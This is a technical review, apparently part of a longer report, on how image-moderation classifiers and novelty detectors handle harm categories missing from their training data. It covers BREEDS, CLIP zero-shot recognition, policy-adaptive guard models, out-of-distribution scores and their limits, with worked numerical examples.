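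The researchers built four such tasks. The broadest had 13 classes, such as mammals and appliances, with 20 subtypes in each. One of the narrowest had 17 classes of living things, such as apes and bears, with four subtypes in each. Standard networks did well on new pictures of the subtypes they had trained on, but their accuracy usually fell by more than 30 percent on the withheld subtypes. The networks that were most accurate on familiar subtypes also tended to keep a larger share of that accuracy on the withheld ones.

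Santurkar and colleagues also tested people on the same change. They showed annotators pictures from two classes at a time, grouped by class but without the class names, and asked them to assign pictures of the withheld subtypes to one group or the other. The annotators were only slightly less accurate on withheld subtypes than on familiar ones. The best network was more accurate than the annotators on familiar subtypes but less accurate on withheld ones.

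Some of the networks' lost accuracy was due to the last layer. When the researchers retrained only that layer, using labelled pictures of the withheld subtypes, accuracy rose considerably but remained below that of a network trained on those subtypes from the start. As in Dietterich's CIFAR-10 experiment, the features already contained some, but not all, of the useful information.

Training methods meant to make networks more robust raised the share of accuracy that survived the change by a few percentage points at most. These methods included adding noise to the training pictures, blanking out random blocks and training on deliberately altered images. *BREEDS* has since become a benchmark for other methods. *Fine-grained Angular Contrastive Learning with Coarse Labels* (2020) reports a method that beat its strongest competitor by more than 4 percent when the training and test subtypes did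 not overlap.

Two differences make it risky to apply the 30 percent figure to moderation, and both suggest that a harm filter could do worse. A *BREEDS* network must choose one of its known classes, while a harm filter can fall back on "safe". The *BREEDS* classes are also visually coherent by design. Santurkar and colleagues removed groupings based on function, such as "covering", which includes both umbrellas and roofs. Moderation categories look more like "covering" than like "dog". A stabbing and a drowning both count as violence because of what they do to the victim, but pictures of them may have little else in common.

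### Recognition from a description

The networks in *BREEDS* had to rely on whatever the new subtype shared with the old ones. Zero-shot learning also gives the classifier a description of the new category. *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) is an early example. In attribute-based recognition, the developer uses pictures of familiar animals to train a classifier for each attribute, such as stripes or hooves. For an animal with no pictures, the developer lists which attributes it has. The system then scores a new picture by how well the attributes detected in it match the list.

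A drowning could be described by the attributes "face under water" and "hands on another person's head". A developer can train a classifier to recognise the first from pictures of swimmers and the second from pictures of hairdressers, without any pictures of drownings. The simplest scheme treats the attributes as independent and multiplies their probabilities to get the score for a drowning. The figures below are invented.

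| Picture | Face under water | Hands on another's head | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drowning | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Swimmer | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Haircut | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |
| Baptism | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

The listed attributes distinguish the drowning from the swimmer and the haircut, but not from the baptism. To separate the drowning from the baptism, the developer needs another attribute, perhaps a sign of struggle, and pictures to train the classifier to recognise it.

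CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, replaces the hand-made list with ordinary text. It consists of two networks, one that turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers) and one that does the same for a piece of text. OpenAI trained them together on a very large number of pictures with captions, so that a picture's vector would lie close to the vector of its own caption and far from those of other captions. This general training, which comes before any training for a particular task, is called pretraining. For an image vector v and a text vector t, the measure of closeness is the cosine similarity:

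sim(v, t) = (v · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom divides by their lengths, so only direction matters. To classify a picture, a user writes one description for each category and picks the one with the highest similarity to the picture.

With one harmful and one harmless description, CLIP's two similarities give a logit, which converts to a probability as in the invented filter:

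s = k · [sim(v, t_harm) − sim(v, t_safe)]

The constant k is a scale that the model learns in training. If k is 100 and a picture has a similarity of 0.27 to "a person held under water by force" and 0.24 to "people swimming", the logit is 3 and the probability of harm is 0.95.

If all the vectors have length 1, the logit can also be written as s = k(t_harm − t_safe) · v. This is a weighted sum of image features, like the logit of the violence filter, except that the weights come from the two descriptions. Writing a new description therefore gives the classifier new weights in seconds, with no labelled pictures. The image vector v stays the same, however, so if the image network produces almost the same vector for a drowning as for a swimming lesson, no description will separate them.

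### How often the concept occurred in pretraining

CLIP learns its image features from its pretraining pictures, so its success with a new description may depend on what those pictures showed. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, using 4,029 concepts from 27 standard evaluation datasets. Most were objects, but some were actions, such as diving and brushing teeth. They counted how often each concept occurred in five pretraining collections, the largest of which had about 400 million pairs of pictures and captions. They counted a pair only if the caption contained the concept's words and a separate image-tagging model found the concept in the picture.

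They then compared these counts with the accuracy of ten CLIP models. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

accuracy ≈ a + c · log₁₀(number of occurrences)

Each tenfold increase in examples added about the same number of percentage points. If going from 1,000 to 10,000 pictures of a concept added ten points, the next ten points would take 100,000 pictures. The trend also held when the models had to find the right picture for a caption, and for 24 models that generate images from text.

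A common concept probably has more pretraining pictures that resemble the test pictures, and this alone could produce the trend. To check, Udandarao and colleagues took a collection of 200 million pairs, removed the 50 million most similar to the test sets and tested models trained on the rest. Accuracy fell substantially overall but was still higher for frequent concepts than for rare ones. The trend also appeared in models trained entirely on synthetic pictures and captions.

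More than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the collections, and the same concepts tended to be rare in all of them. The researchers chose 290 of the rarest, including eggnog, the worm snake and the tropical kingbird, and gathered 130,000 test pictures. All 40 CLIP models tested did worse on these pictures than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points. The gap appeared to narrow as the models got larger.

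This is a correlation, and rare concepts may also be harder for other reasons. Many of the 290, for example, are species that a layperson would struggle to name. The study measured ordinary concepts, not harms, so it gives no accuracy figure for drownings. Its results are still a reason to expect that a written description will work better for a street fight, which people photograph often, than for a kind of violence that rarely appears with an accurate caption. Even in the collections used for training, captions can be poor guides to content. In 5 to 36 percent of the pairs, depending on the collection, the picture and caption had no concept in common.

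### Unseen by the filter, seen in pretraining

An image network may have been pretrained on pictures of a category that is missing from the filter's labelled training set. For example, if a developer trains a violence filter on top of CLIP using a labelled set with no drownings, CLIP's pretraining data may still have included them.

General image collections contain plenty of harmful material. Xu and colleagues built their training set, which covers nine kinds of harm, by searching LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web pictures that developers use to pretrain models like CLIP. In *LlavaGuard*, Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) ran their moderation model over the 1.3 million pictures in ImageNet. It rated about 20,000 of them as unsafe. It assigned about 36,000 to its category for weapons and substance abuse, and classed 11,000 of those as breaking the rules. ImageNet also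 has labelled classes for rifles and assault rifles. A filter that starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet may therefore have a feature for guns before it is trained on any examples of violence.

This earlier exposure makes success on an "unseen" category hard to interpret. A model that recognises a harm from a one-line description may have generalised from other harms, or its pretraining data may have included thousands of captioned pictures of that harm. Researchers can check by searching the pretraining data when they are public, as Udandarao and colleagues did, but outsiders cannot do this for a commercial model whose data are secret.

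### Moderation models that read a written policy

CLIP compares a picture with a short phrase. Newer moderation models take a whole policy as input, with definitions and exceptions, and output text. Developers make most of them by fine-tuning a general vision-language model, which means training it further on labelled moderation examples.

LlavaGuard takes a picture and a policy, and returns a rating of safe or unsafe, the category concerned and a short reason. Its default policy has nine categories, including hate, violence, self-harm and animal cruelty. Helff and colleagues fine-tuned it on 4,571 examples from a research database of morally charged pictures and from web searches. On their test set, the larger version found 91.4 percent of the unsafe pictures, while the general model they built it from found 29.2 percent. The test pictures were new, but they came from the same nine categories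 as the training pictures.

The paper also tests how the model responds to policy changes, but only to ones that relax the rules. Helff and colleagues took pictures that broke a rule, declared that category permitted and counted how often the model changed its rating to safe. A model can pass this test by rating every picture safe, regardless of the policy. Llama Guard 3 Vision, a competing model from Meta, did almost exactly that. It found only 0.56 percent of the unsafe pictures, and the paper's scores imply that it got every permitted exception right. The main experiments never leave a category out of training and then introduce it through the policy, so they do not measure recall on an unseen category.

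Meta designed Llama Guard 3 Vision for a different job, which is to check a user's prompt, which may include a picture, or a chatbot's written reply. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) reports strong results on internal benchmarks that follow the MLCommons taxonomy, a shared list of hazards. These benchmarks cannot measure performance on hazards outside that list. Google's ShieldGemma 2 is an image-moderation model with 4 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. *ShieldGemma 2* (Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that generates varied and deliberately difficult training images. Generated images can fill a gap in the training data only if someone has first identified the missing category.

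VModA (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) needs no labelled examples of a harm because it relies on general models and careful prompting. A vision-language model checks the whole picture and enlarged parts of it against written rules. If it finds no violation, it describes the picture at several levels of detail, and a language model checks the descriptions against the rules. The researchers report accuracy up to 54.3 percent better than existing commercial and academic tools. However, any harm in their test sets may have appeared in the general models' pretraining.

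They also give examples of general models failing at this work without such aids. One model described a pornographic picture as a person "attending to another person" outdoors, leaving out the sexual content. Another refused to say whether a picture broke the rules. A language model that receives only the first model's description has nothing to match against a ban on pornography, however well the ban is written.

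### Tests with new categories and new policies

Xu and colleagues come closest to testing a model on withheld categories. They trained their model, SafeVision, on nine kinds of harm plus safe pictures, then tested it on eight categories that they describe as new: alcohol, blood, bullying, cocaine, fire, guns, gambling and cults. For each new category, they gave it a written policy and four written examples, but no example pictures. They report that SafeVision did about as well as general vision-language models, including GPT-4o, and much better than two specialised moderation models.

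Several of the eight new categories overlapped heavily with the training categories, which included weapons and substance abuse, violence, and disasters and emergencies. These cover much of guns, cocaine, blood and fire. Gambling and cults are better tests, because no training category obviously includes them. The smaller version of SafeVision, with 2 billion parameters, performed poorly on the new categories. It tended to sort pictures into its training categories even when the prompt defined different ones.

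A low score on an outside test set can also have causes other than an unseen category. Xu and colleagues report that a version of LlavaGuard scored 0.000 on sets of hanging and weapon pictures, which they count as unseen categories, but LlavaGuard's nine categories include both self-harm and weapons. The rules or the prompt may explain the score. For example, LlavaGuard learned that some pictures of weapons are acceptable, and accepting them would count as an error on a test set that labels every gun a violation.

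Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, applied different rules to the same pictures. They used an image editor to make a safe version of each unsafe picture, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera. People then labelled the pairs under five policies, ranging from L1, which allowed everything, to L5, which banned even a kiss. 59 percent of the pictures violated L5.

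Fine-tuning on one policy could wipe out a model's ability to follow another. After ordinary fine-tuning on L1, the general model Qwen2.5-VL rated everything safe, whatever the policy said. Piao and colleagues also tested QwenGuard, a model from the same family fine-tuned on LlavaGuard's data. QwenGuard had improved at LlavaGuard's policy, scoring 84.6 on LlavaGuard's own test, but had become worse at following unfamiliar ones. It scored only 32.8 across the five policies, compared with 48.7 for the general model. The researchers then trained a model on the same data by reinforcement learning, which rewards a correct verdict instead of making the model imitate an example answer. This model lost much less, scoring 45.6 across the five policies.

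L5 is the most revealing of the five for unseen categories, because it bans ordinary affection, which appears on no standard list of harms. The general model's F1 score there was 70.3, lower than it would have got by flagging every picture. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged pictures that really break the rules. Flagging every picture would give perfect recall and a precision of 59 percent, for an F1 of 2 × 0.59 / 1.59, or about 74. Of the models that Piao and colleagues tested under L5, only one beat that score, with 84.4, and it had been trained on L5 itself.

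Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, withheld policies on a larger scale. They wrote different rules for each of seven risk areas, such as nudity, violence and regulated goods, to suit different settings. A medical site might allow nudity that a family site would block. They labelled the pictures with a method close to attribute-based recognition, in which three vision-language models recorded attributes such as "real weapon" or "medical context" and fixed rules turned these into a verdict. They then trained their own model, PolicyShiftGuard, and tested it on 16 policies of the kind it had learned and 12 held back from training. Guessing would score about 50 percent.

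| System | Accuracy on familiar policies (%) | Accuracy on withheld policies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard, 7 billion parameters | 86.3 | 69.9 |
| PolicyShiftGuard, 3 billion parameters | 86.6 | 61.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.1 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6 | 68.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 52.0 | 50.7 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 51.4 | 50.2 |
| People | 88.0 | 90.0 |

"Familiar" and "withheld" refer only to PolicyShiftGuard's training. The larger version lost about 16 points on the withheld policies, and its F1 fell from 86.8 to 67.0. People, Gemini and GPT-5.4 all did slightly better on the withheld policies than on the familiar ones, so greater difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole loss. Part of PolicyShiftGuard's lead on the familiar policies must have come from training on similar rules. Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma 2 did little better than guessing on either set.

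Song and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which gave credit only when a system correctly judged the same picture under two policies that require opposite verdicts. The larger PolicyShiftGuard's score fell only slightly, from 73.8 to 70.4 on the withheld policies, where Gemini scored 55.9. Its training had included many such pairs, which seems to have taught it to look for the difference between two rules. That skill could help a moderation team that often revises its rules.

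The withheld policies still belonged to the same seven risk areas. For example, a model may receive an unseen policy about cannabis after it has already learned to recognise cannabis. The results of Song and colleagues are therefore better evidence about changing the rules for known content than about recognising a new kind of content.

### Can a description replace examples?

One view is that a good description can stand in for labelled pictures. Human moderators can apply a new sentence in a platform's rules without studying thousands of examples. Gemini's result supports this view, because it scored 78 percent on the withheld policies, 12 points below people, without any fine-tuning on Song's training set. Vision-language models also have an advantage over CLIP's single weighted sum. They can detect that a face is under water, that another person's hands are holding it there and that a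 bystander looks horrified, and then draw a conclusion from all three, even if they have never been shown that combination labelled "violence".

The opposing view is that a description only selects among features the model already has. For CLIP this follows from the formula, since the words change the weights but not the image vector. A larger model can combine what it detects more freely, but it still has to detect it, and in the example from Bao and colleagues the description omitted the sexual content. Training on harmful pictures also seems to improve what a model detects. When Piao and colleagues trained a general model to describe about 100,000 harmful pictures frankly, without safe or unsafe labels, its F1 on an outside benchmark rose from 41.7 to 67.0.

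The two views are more compatible than they appear, because they concern different kinds of examples. A description can often replace labelled examples of a new category if the model learned to recognise the category's parts during pretraining, but it cannot replace the pictures needed to learn those parts. A rule against "holding a person under water" is promising because submerged faces and gripping hands are common in ordinary photographs, though telling a drowning from a baptism or a swimming lesson is harder. A rule against an extremist symbol is less promising if the symbol hardly ever appeared in the pretraining data. The model may process the symbol's name correctly but fail to recognise the symbol in an image, although a developer could help by describing its shape.

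None of these moderation studies removed a kind of harm from both pretraining and fine-tuning, which would separate the two views most clearly. Pretraining a large model again without one category is expensive, and finding every picture of that category among hundreds of millions is difficult. For a service that wants to add a rule, it is more practical to compare a specialised moderation model with the general model it was fine-tuned from. QwenGuard's results suggest that the specialised model can be the worse choice for a rule outside its training, even when it is far better at the rules it was trained on.

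## Whether a classifier can signal that it does not recognise an image

A picture of a drowning may still reach a moderator if a novelty detector marks it as unfamiliar, even when neither the filter's features nor a written rule can identify it. Most such detectors compute a single familiarity score from numbers that a trained classifier already produces for every picture, and flag the picture if its score falls below a threshold.

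### Scores from the logits

A classifier with K categories computes K logits, s₁ to s_K. The softmax formula turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_c = e^(s_c) / Σ_k e^(s_k)

The oldest and simplest novelty score is the maximum softmax probability, the largest of these values. The detector treats a picture as unfamiliar if no category receives a high probability. The maximum logit score skips the softmax step and uses the largest logit. The energy score combines all the logits:

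energy score = ln Σ_k e^(s_k)

It is close to the maximum logit when one category dominates, and higher when several logits are large. For all three scores, a low value suggests that the image is novel.

An invented classifier of beaches, streets and kitchens shows how the scores differ. Its training data included beach cafés but no deserts.

| Picture | Logits (beach, street, kitchen) | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Energy score |
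|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | 9, 5, 4 | 0.976 | 9 | 9.02 |
| Beach café | 8, 7.8, 7.7 | 0.391 | 8 | 8.94 |
| Desert | 5, 1, 0 | 0.976 | 5 | 5.02 |

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the desert gets the same probability as the beach. A softmax threshold of 0.9 would pass the desert and flag the café, which is familiar but fits several labels. The other two scores also depend on the overall level of the logits, and rank the desert as the least familiar picture.

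None of these scores work on a filter with a single harm logit. It computes only two probabilities, p for harmful and 1 − p for safe, and the maximum softmax probability is the larger of the two. In the earlier worked example, that is 0.968 for the drowning and 0.953 for the knife attack, so the drowning would count as the more familiar picture. A low harm logit doesn't show that a picture is unfamiliar either, because most harmless pictures have one. To use these scores, a service would have to run a second classifier with many categories, perhaps of objects or scenes, alongside the filter.

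### Scores from the features

Other detectors look at the features before the last layer combines them. The Mahalanobis score measures how far a picture's features z lie from the average features μ_c of the nearest known category:

score = −min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies among the training pictures and how the features vary together. If the features vary independently, the formula divides each squared difference by that feature's variance and adds up the results, so a difference counts for more in a feature that usually varies little.

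To compute this score for the violence filter, suppose that its harmless training pictures average 0.02 for wounds, 0.02 for weapons and 0.2 for grip, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.25. The drowning, with values of 0, 0 and 0.4, has a squared distance of 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.72. The hug at the railway station, with values of 0, 0 and 1, has a squared distance of 10.32. A detector using this score would flag the hug much more readily than the drowning, because none of the filter's features distinguishes drownings from the harmless training pictures.

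*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) introduced OpenMax, a method that adds an "unknown" category to a classifier's output. For each existing category, OpenMax averages the logits of the correctly classified training pictures and fits a statistical curve to the distances of the pictures farthest from that average. The curve converts a new picture's distance from the average into a probability that the picture is an outlier. OpenMax then moves a corresponding part of the leading categories' logits to the "unknown" category and recomputes the probabilities.

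Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 images, including 15,000 from unseen categories and 15,000 artificial pictures made to fool networks. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the images correctly than softmax with its best threshold. They acknowledge that OpenMax will probably not reject an unseen category that is a close variant of a known one.

### How researchers measure a detector

AUROC, called AUC earlier, stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". To draw the curve, an evaluator tries every threshold and plots the share of novel pictures flagged against the share of familiar pictures flagged. The area under it is 1 for perfect separation of novel from familiar pictures and 0.5 for guessing.

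AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a service has to choose one. FPR@95 measures performance at a single, fairly realistic threshold. The evaluator sets the threshold so that 95 percent of familiar pictures pass, then measures the share of novel pictures that also pass. The name can mislead because "familiar" counts as the positive result, so a false positive is a novel picture accepted as familiar, which in moderation would be a miss. Lower values are better, and random guessing gives 95 percent.

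### Answers to the wrong questions

Li and colleagues argue that no adjustment to these formulas will make them reliable, because they measure the wrong things. Feature-based detectors measure how far a picture's features are from those seen in training. Logit-based detectors measure the uncertainty in the classifier's choice among known labels. Neither measurement establishes whether the picture comes from somewhere the training data did not cover, which is what a service wants to know.

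In one experiment, a network learned to tell apart three CIFAR-10 categories (aeroplanes, cats and trucks) with 95 percent accuracy. Nothing in training had required it to tell cats from dogs, and its features for the two overlapped almost entirely. When the network was shown dogs, the Mahalanobis score detected them with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

A network with only three categories is easy to criticise, so Li and colleagues also tested four networks trained on the 1,000 standard ImageNet categories. To find out how much of the error came from the features and how much from the scores, they trained an "oracle" for each network and each collection of novel pictures. The oracle was a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both familiar and novel pictures. On the harder collections, even the oracle confused some novel pictures with familiar ones, and they call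 this remaining error irreducible. The word is a little strong, since a more flexible classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot, but a detector in use would have no labelled novel pictures to learn from.

The Mahalanobis score fell well short of the oracle, partly because it gives weight to features unrelated to the novelty. Restricting it to the most useful directions in feature space raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but finding those directions required the novel images. The directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD, a collection from categories outside the standard 1,000, also made the score worse at detecting textures and wildlife.

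Logit-based scores mistook some familiar images for novel ones and some novel images for familiar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several categories, which can lower a network's confidence in any one label. When Li and colleagues compared these familiar but ambiguous pictures with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Novel pictures can also receive a confident label. On photographs of striped textures, every logit-based score performed at about chance level. Li and colleagues' car-and-truck classifier, mentioned earlier, labelled dogs as trucks as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

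Across 14 networks and three collections of novel pictures, the maximum softmax probability had an average FPR@95 of 66.5 percent. The averages for the maximum logit, the energy score and a related measure were also above 60 percent. A service that wrongly flagged 5 percent of its familiar pictures as novel would still fail to flag most of the novel ones.

Flawed test data may account for part of this. Rabinowitz and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 20 percent of Textures, one of the three collections, overlaps with ImageNet's categories. A network that accepts such a picture as familiar is right, but the benchmark counts it as an error. The overlap cannot explain the whole result, though. With the softmax score, ResNet-50, a standard network, accepted 66 percent of Textures and 77 percent of ImageNet-OOD, whose categories do not overlap with those used in training.

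Another approach is to train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a sign that an image is novel. Li and colleagues object that this measures uncertainty about the networks' weights, which shrinks with more training images from the known categories even though novel images remain just as novel. When they tested a related statistical method on a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, it became worse at detecting novel images as the training set grew.

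### Why no detector can cover every novelty

A generative model estimates how probable a picture is under the training data without using labels, so a low probability suggests that the picture shows something new. Such models have failed on cases that look easy. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) discuss models trained on animals and vehicles that gave higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to pictures of animals and vehicles. They attribute this to errors in the models' estimates. A collection of animals and vehicles of any size would never include a house number, so a perfect model should give that picture a probability of zero.

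Li and colleagues doubt that better estimates would be enough, because probability measures how common a picture is. Their example is a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that tracked the frequency of each breed would typically rate any dog as 100 times more novel than any cat, although both animals are familiar. In their experiments, models that fitted the familiar data better were not consistently better at detecting novel data. Uploads to a large service include many rare, harmless pictures, so the objection matters for moderation even if Zhang and colleagues are right about the house numbers.

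Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every detector that judges one picture at a time. A detector reduces each picture to a single score, and many different pictures share the same score. Given a stream of familiar pictures P, one can therefore construct a different stream Q whose scores occur in the same proportions. For every threshold t,

Pr_Q(score < t) = Pr_P(score < t)

A detector that gives novel pictures the same scores as familiar ones flags both equally often, which is no better than guessing. If certain pictures of drownings get the same scores as certain beach photographs, swapping one set for the other leaves the number of alarms unchanged. This failure is provably possible even for a detector with a perfect model of the distribution of familiar pictures, so collecting more of them does not help.

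The theorem implies that every detector has such blind spots, but not that they are common or that any particular harm falls into one. A detector may work very well on a stated range of novelties, but no developer can guarantee that it will detect "anything unusual".

Zhang and colleagues also show that perfect detection is impossible if some pictures could belong to either a familiar or a novel category. A frame from a lifeguard's training exercise, for example, might look the same as one from a real drowning. No score computed from the frame alone could then tell the two apart, so a moderator would need the caption or the rest of the video.

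### The familiarity trap

A new category is hardest to detect when it resembles a known one. Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, use the term "familiarity trap" for cases where a classifier confidently mistakes a new category for a similar known one. One of their examples is an app that identifies mushrooms, which should not confidently report an edible species when shown a similar poisonous one that was missing from its training data.

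Lang and colleagues measured the effect with wildlife photographs. They trained some networks on 745 bird species and others on 1,501 insect species, starting from random weights so that the networks could not have seen the withheld species in pretraining. They grouped the withheld species by their distance from the known ones in the biological family tree. For the nearest group, new species in a familiar genus, the maximum logit gave an AUROC of 0.680 for birds and 0.753 for insects.

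More distant species were generally easier to detect, but the most distant group, plants and fungi, was harder to detect than the second most distant. Lang and colleagues suggest this is because plants had often appeared in the background of the bird and insect photographs shown to the networks. The maximum logit was the best score for most groups, but disagreement between five networks worked better for plants and fungi.

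They also tried to fix this problem in training by discouraging the networks from learning features that related species share. This raised the AUROC for the nearest species only to 0.699 for birds and 0.766 for insects, and made distant species harder to detect.

A new category that resembles the old ones is harder to detect as novel but, as Lang and colleagues point out, easier for zero-shot recognition to handle. For a harm filter, the result depends on which known pictures the new category resembles. A photograph of a dog attack looks like familiar violence, so the filter may flag it even if a novelty detector does not. A drowning in a swimming pool looks like a swimming lesson, so the filter passes it, and a novelty detector is likely to pass it too. Novelty detection should help most with harmful pictures that resemble nothing in the training set.

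### Training on examples of the unfamiliar

Instead of relying on a network's ordinary scores, a developer can train it to be unsure about unfamiliar pictures. Outlier exposure adds a second collection of pictures from outside the known categories and minimises

average loss on familiar pictures + α · average loss on outliers

The target for an outlier is an equal probability for every known category, which is 0.1 each for a network with ten categories. The constant α sets how much the outliers count.

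Li and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 in the usual way and another with outlier exposure. The second was better at detecting most of the novel collections, but not handwritten digits, which probably differ too much from the photographs used as outliers. It was also less accurate on the known categories. When the pictures showed known objects in a changed style or quality, accuracy fell by more than 10 percent. A similar loss in a violence filter would make it worse at recognising drawn or blurred versions of harms it had learned, so the service would get some warning of new subtypes but miss more of the old ones.

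A developer can also add an "other" category and train the network to assign the outliers to it. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) describes how the logit for this category enters the softmax formula, so that a high value lowers the probability of every known category. Unlike the scores above, this gives the network a direct output for images that belong to none of the known categories.

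Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to "other", because they resemble cups. It failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Li and colleagues conclude that the method works only if the outliers used in training resemble the unfamiliar images that appear later.

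This requirement is awkward for moderation. A service can easily collect unusual harmless pictures to use as outliers. If it can also collect and label harmful ones, it might as well train the filter on them directly.

### Stronger networks and better scores

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, are more optimistic about ordinary classifiers. They found that classifiers with higher accuracy on known categories were better at detecting unknown ones. When they improved the training of a standard network, its maximum softmax probability became competitive with the best specialised methods, and sometimes beat them. They recommended using the maximum logit instead, because unfamiliar pictures tend to produce features of smaller magnitude, and softmax discards information about magnitude.

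Later results support the main finding but limit it. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that, among the weaker ones, detection improved almost linearly with accuracy. For networks with ImageNet accuracy of about 75 percent or more, detection of ImageNet-OOD images varied more and depended heavily on the pretraining data. The advantage of the maximum logit is also uncertain. Rabinowitz and colleagues compared the maximum logit with the softmax score on five networks and four collections of novel images, and the softmax score did better in 18 of 20 comparisons.

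Sivaprasad and Fritz look for the presence of something new as well as the absence of familiar features. They use a special kind of network, called a B-cos network, whose calculation for any one picture collapses into a single set of weights. Those weights can be displayed as an image showing which parts of the picture contributed to the output. If the weights match the picture poorly, the network has left much of its content unexplained. The novelty score is

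1 − cos(explanation, picture)

and the method adds it to an ordinary distance score. In a drowning photograph, a submerged face that the network had never learned to represent could thus count as evidence of novelty, where the usual scores would ignore it.

Sivaprasad and Fritz report up to 40 percent fewer false negatives than with the distance score alone. However, they counted these errors after using the correct answers to choose the best threshold for each category. A service would have to set its threshold without those answers, so it could expect a smaller gain. On a benchmark that pairs each normal category with the new category most easily confused with it, such as aeroplanes with rockets, the AUROC rose from 0.894 for the best earlier method to 0.911. These tests also treat only one category at a time as normal, whereas harmless uploads are far more varied.

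COSTARR, the method of Rabinowitz and colleagues, tries to recover information that the last layer suppresses with small weights. It takes the category m with the highest logit and multiplies the picture's features z by that category's weights w_m, entry by entry. It then joins this list to the original features and compares the result with the average list μ_m for the category's training pictures:

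C = ½ · (1 + cos([z, z ⊙ w_m], μ_m))

The COSTARR score is C multiplied by the highest logit, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. In one ImageNet category, the average logit was 8.96 for known pictures and 8.14 for unknown pictures that the network had assigned to the category, so the logits hardly separated the two groups. The average COSTARR score was 0.647 for the known pictures and 0.369 for the unknown ones.

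Rabinowitz and colleagues measured overall accuracy at a threshold set in advance on other pictures, which is closer to real use than choosing the best threshold for the test pictures themselves. COSTARR came first in all 20 comparisons, usually by a modest margin. On a collection built to avoid overlap with ImageNet, their strongest network's accuracy was 0.744 with the softmax score and 0.788 with COSTARR. The method may suit moderation less well, because it needs a meaningful average for each category, and the average of breakfasts, sunsets and family portraits does not describe a typical harmless picture.

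Broad pretraining most directly addresses the problem in Li and colleagues' dog experiment. A network that has seen millions of varied pictures is likely to have features that separate dogs from cats, whether or not its final task needs them. Li and colleagues agree that such pretraining generally helps. But they found that even the largest version of DINOv2, an image network pretrained on internet-scale data, had more than 5 percent irreducible error on ImageNet-OOD, and the best available score did considerably worse than the oracle. The largest improvements came in networks whose pretraining data had included the collection that the supposedly novel pictures came from. Pretraining may help less when categories differ only in detail. Li, Huang and Guan, in *CLIP-driven Coarse-to-fine Semantic Guidance for Fine-grained Open-set Semi-supervised Learning*, observe that CLIP tends to focus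 on general attributes, which are not enough to separate such categories.

### How many alarms would be useful

Even a fairly good novelty detector can flag many harmless pictures for each harmful one, because very few novel pictures are harmful. Suppose a service's filter passes 1,000,000 uploads as safe. Of these, 979,900 are familiar and harmless, 20,000 are novel and harmless, and 100 are novel and harmful. The detector flags 5 percent of familiar pictures and 40 percent of novel ones, which is an FPR@95 of 60 percent, slightly better than the averages Li and colleagues measured.

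| Kind of upload | Number | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, harmless | 979,900 | 5% | 48,995 |
| Novel, harmless | 20,000 | 40% | 8,000 |
| Novel, harmful | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| All uploads | 1,000,000 | | 57,035 |

Moderators would find one harmful picture in about every 1,426 alarms, and 60 of the 100 harmful pictures would still go online. Reviewing all 57,035 alarms at ten seconds each would take about 158 hours. The detector is still much better than chance, since a random sample of the same number of uploads would contain only about six of the harmful pictures.

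A better novelty score would flag fewer familiar pictures, but most alarms would still be for harmless ones. If the detector flagged 1 percent of familiar pictures instead of 5, it would raise 17,839 alarms, and one in 446 would be for a harmful picture. Even a perfect detector, which flagged every novel picture and no familiar ones, would raise 20,100 alarms. Only one in 201 would be for a harmful picture, because most novel pictures show harmless things like unusual costumes or new gadgets.

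The service therefore also needs a way to sort the alarms by likely harm. The filter's own score would not help much, because the filter has already passed all these pictures. A vision-language model given a written policy might do better. If it flagged 80 percent of the harmful pictures and 2 percent of the harmless ones among the original 57,035 alarms, moderators would receive about 1,172 pictures, of which 32 would be harmful. If the service ran the same model on all 1,000,000 uploads, it would catch 80 of the 100 harmful pictures, but moderators would review about 20,000 pictures.

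## What audits of image-safety filters have found

Audits of image-safety filters have found large differences in recall between kinds of harm, but they seldom establish the cause. A filter may miss a picture because its training data contained nothing similar, because its threshold is high, because its developer never counted such pictures as harmful, or because the auditors' label is debatable. An experiment can separate these causes only if it changes one and holds the others fixed. Most audits test finished filters, whose training data outsiders often cannot inspect.

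### Eleven kinds of harm and eight classifiers

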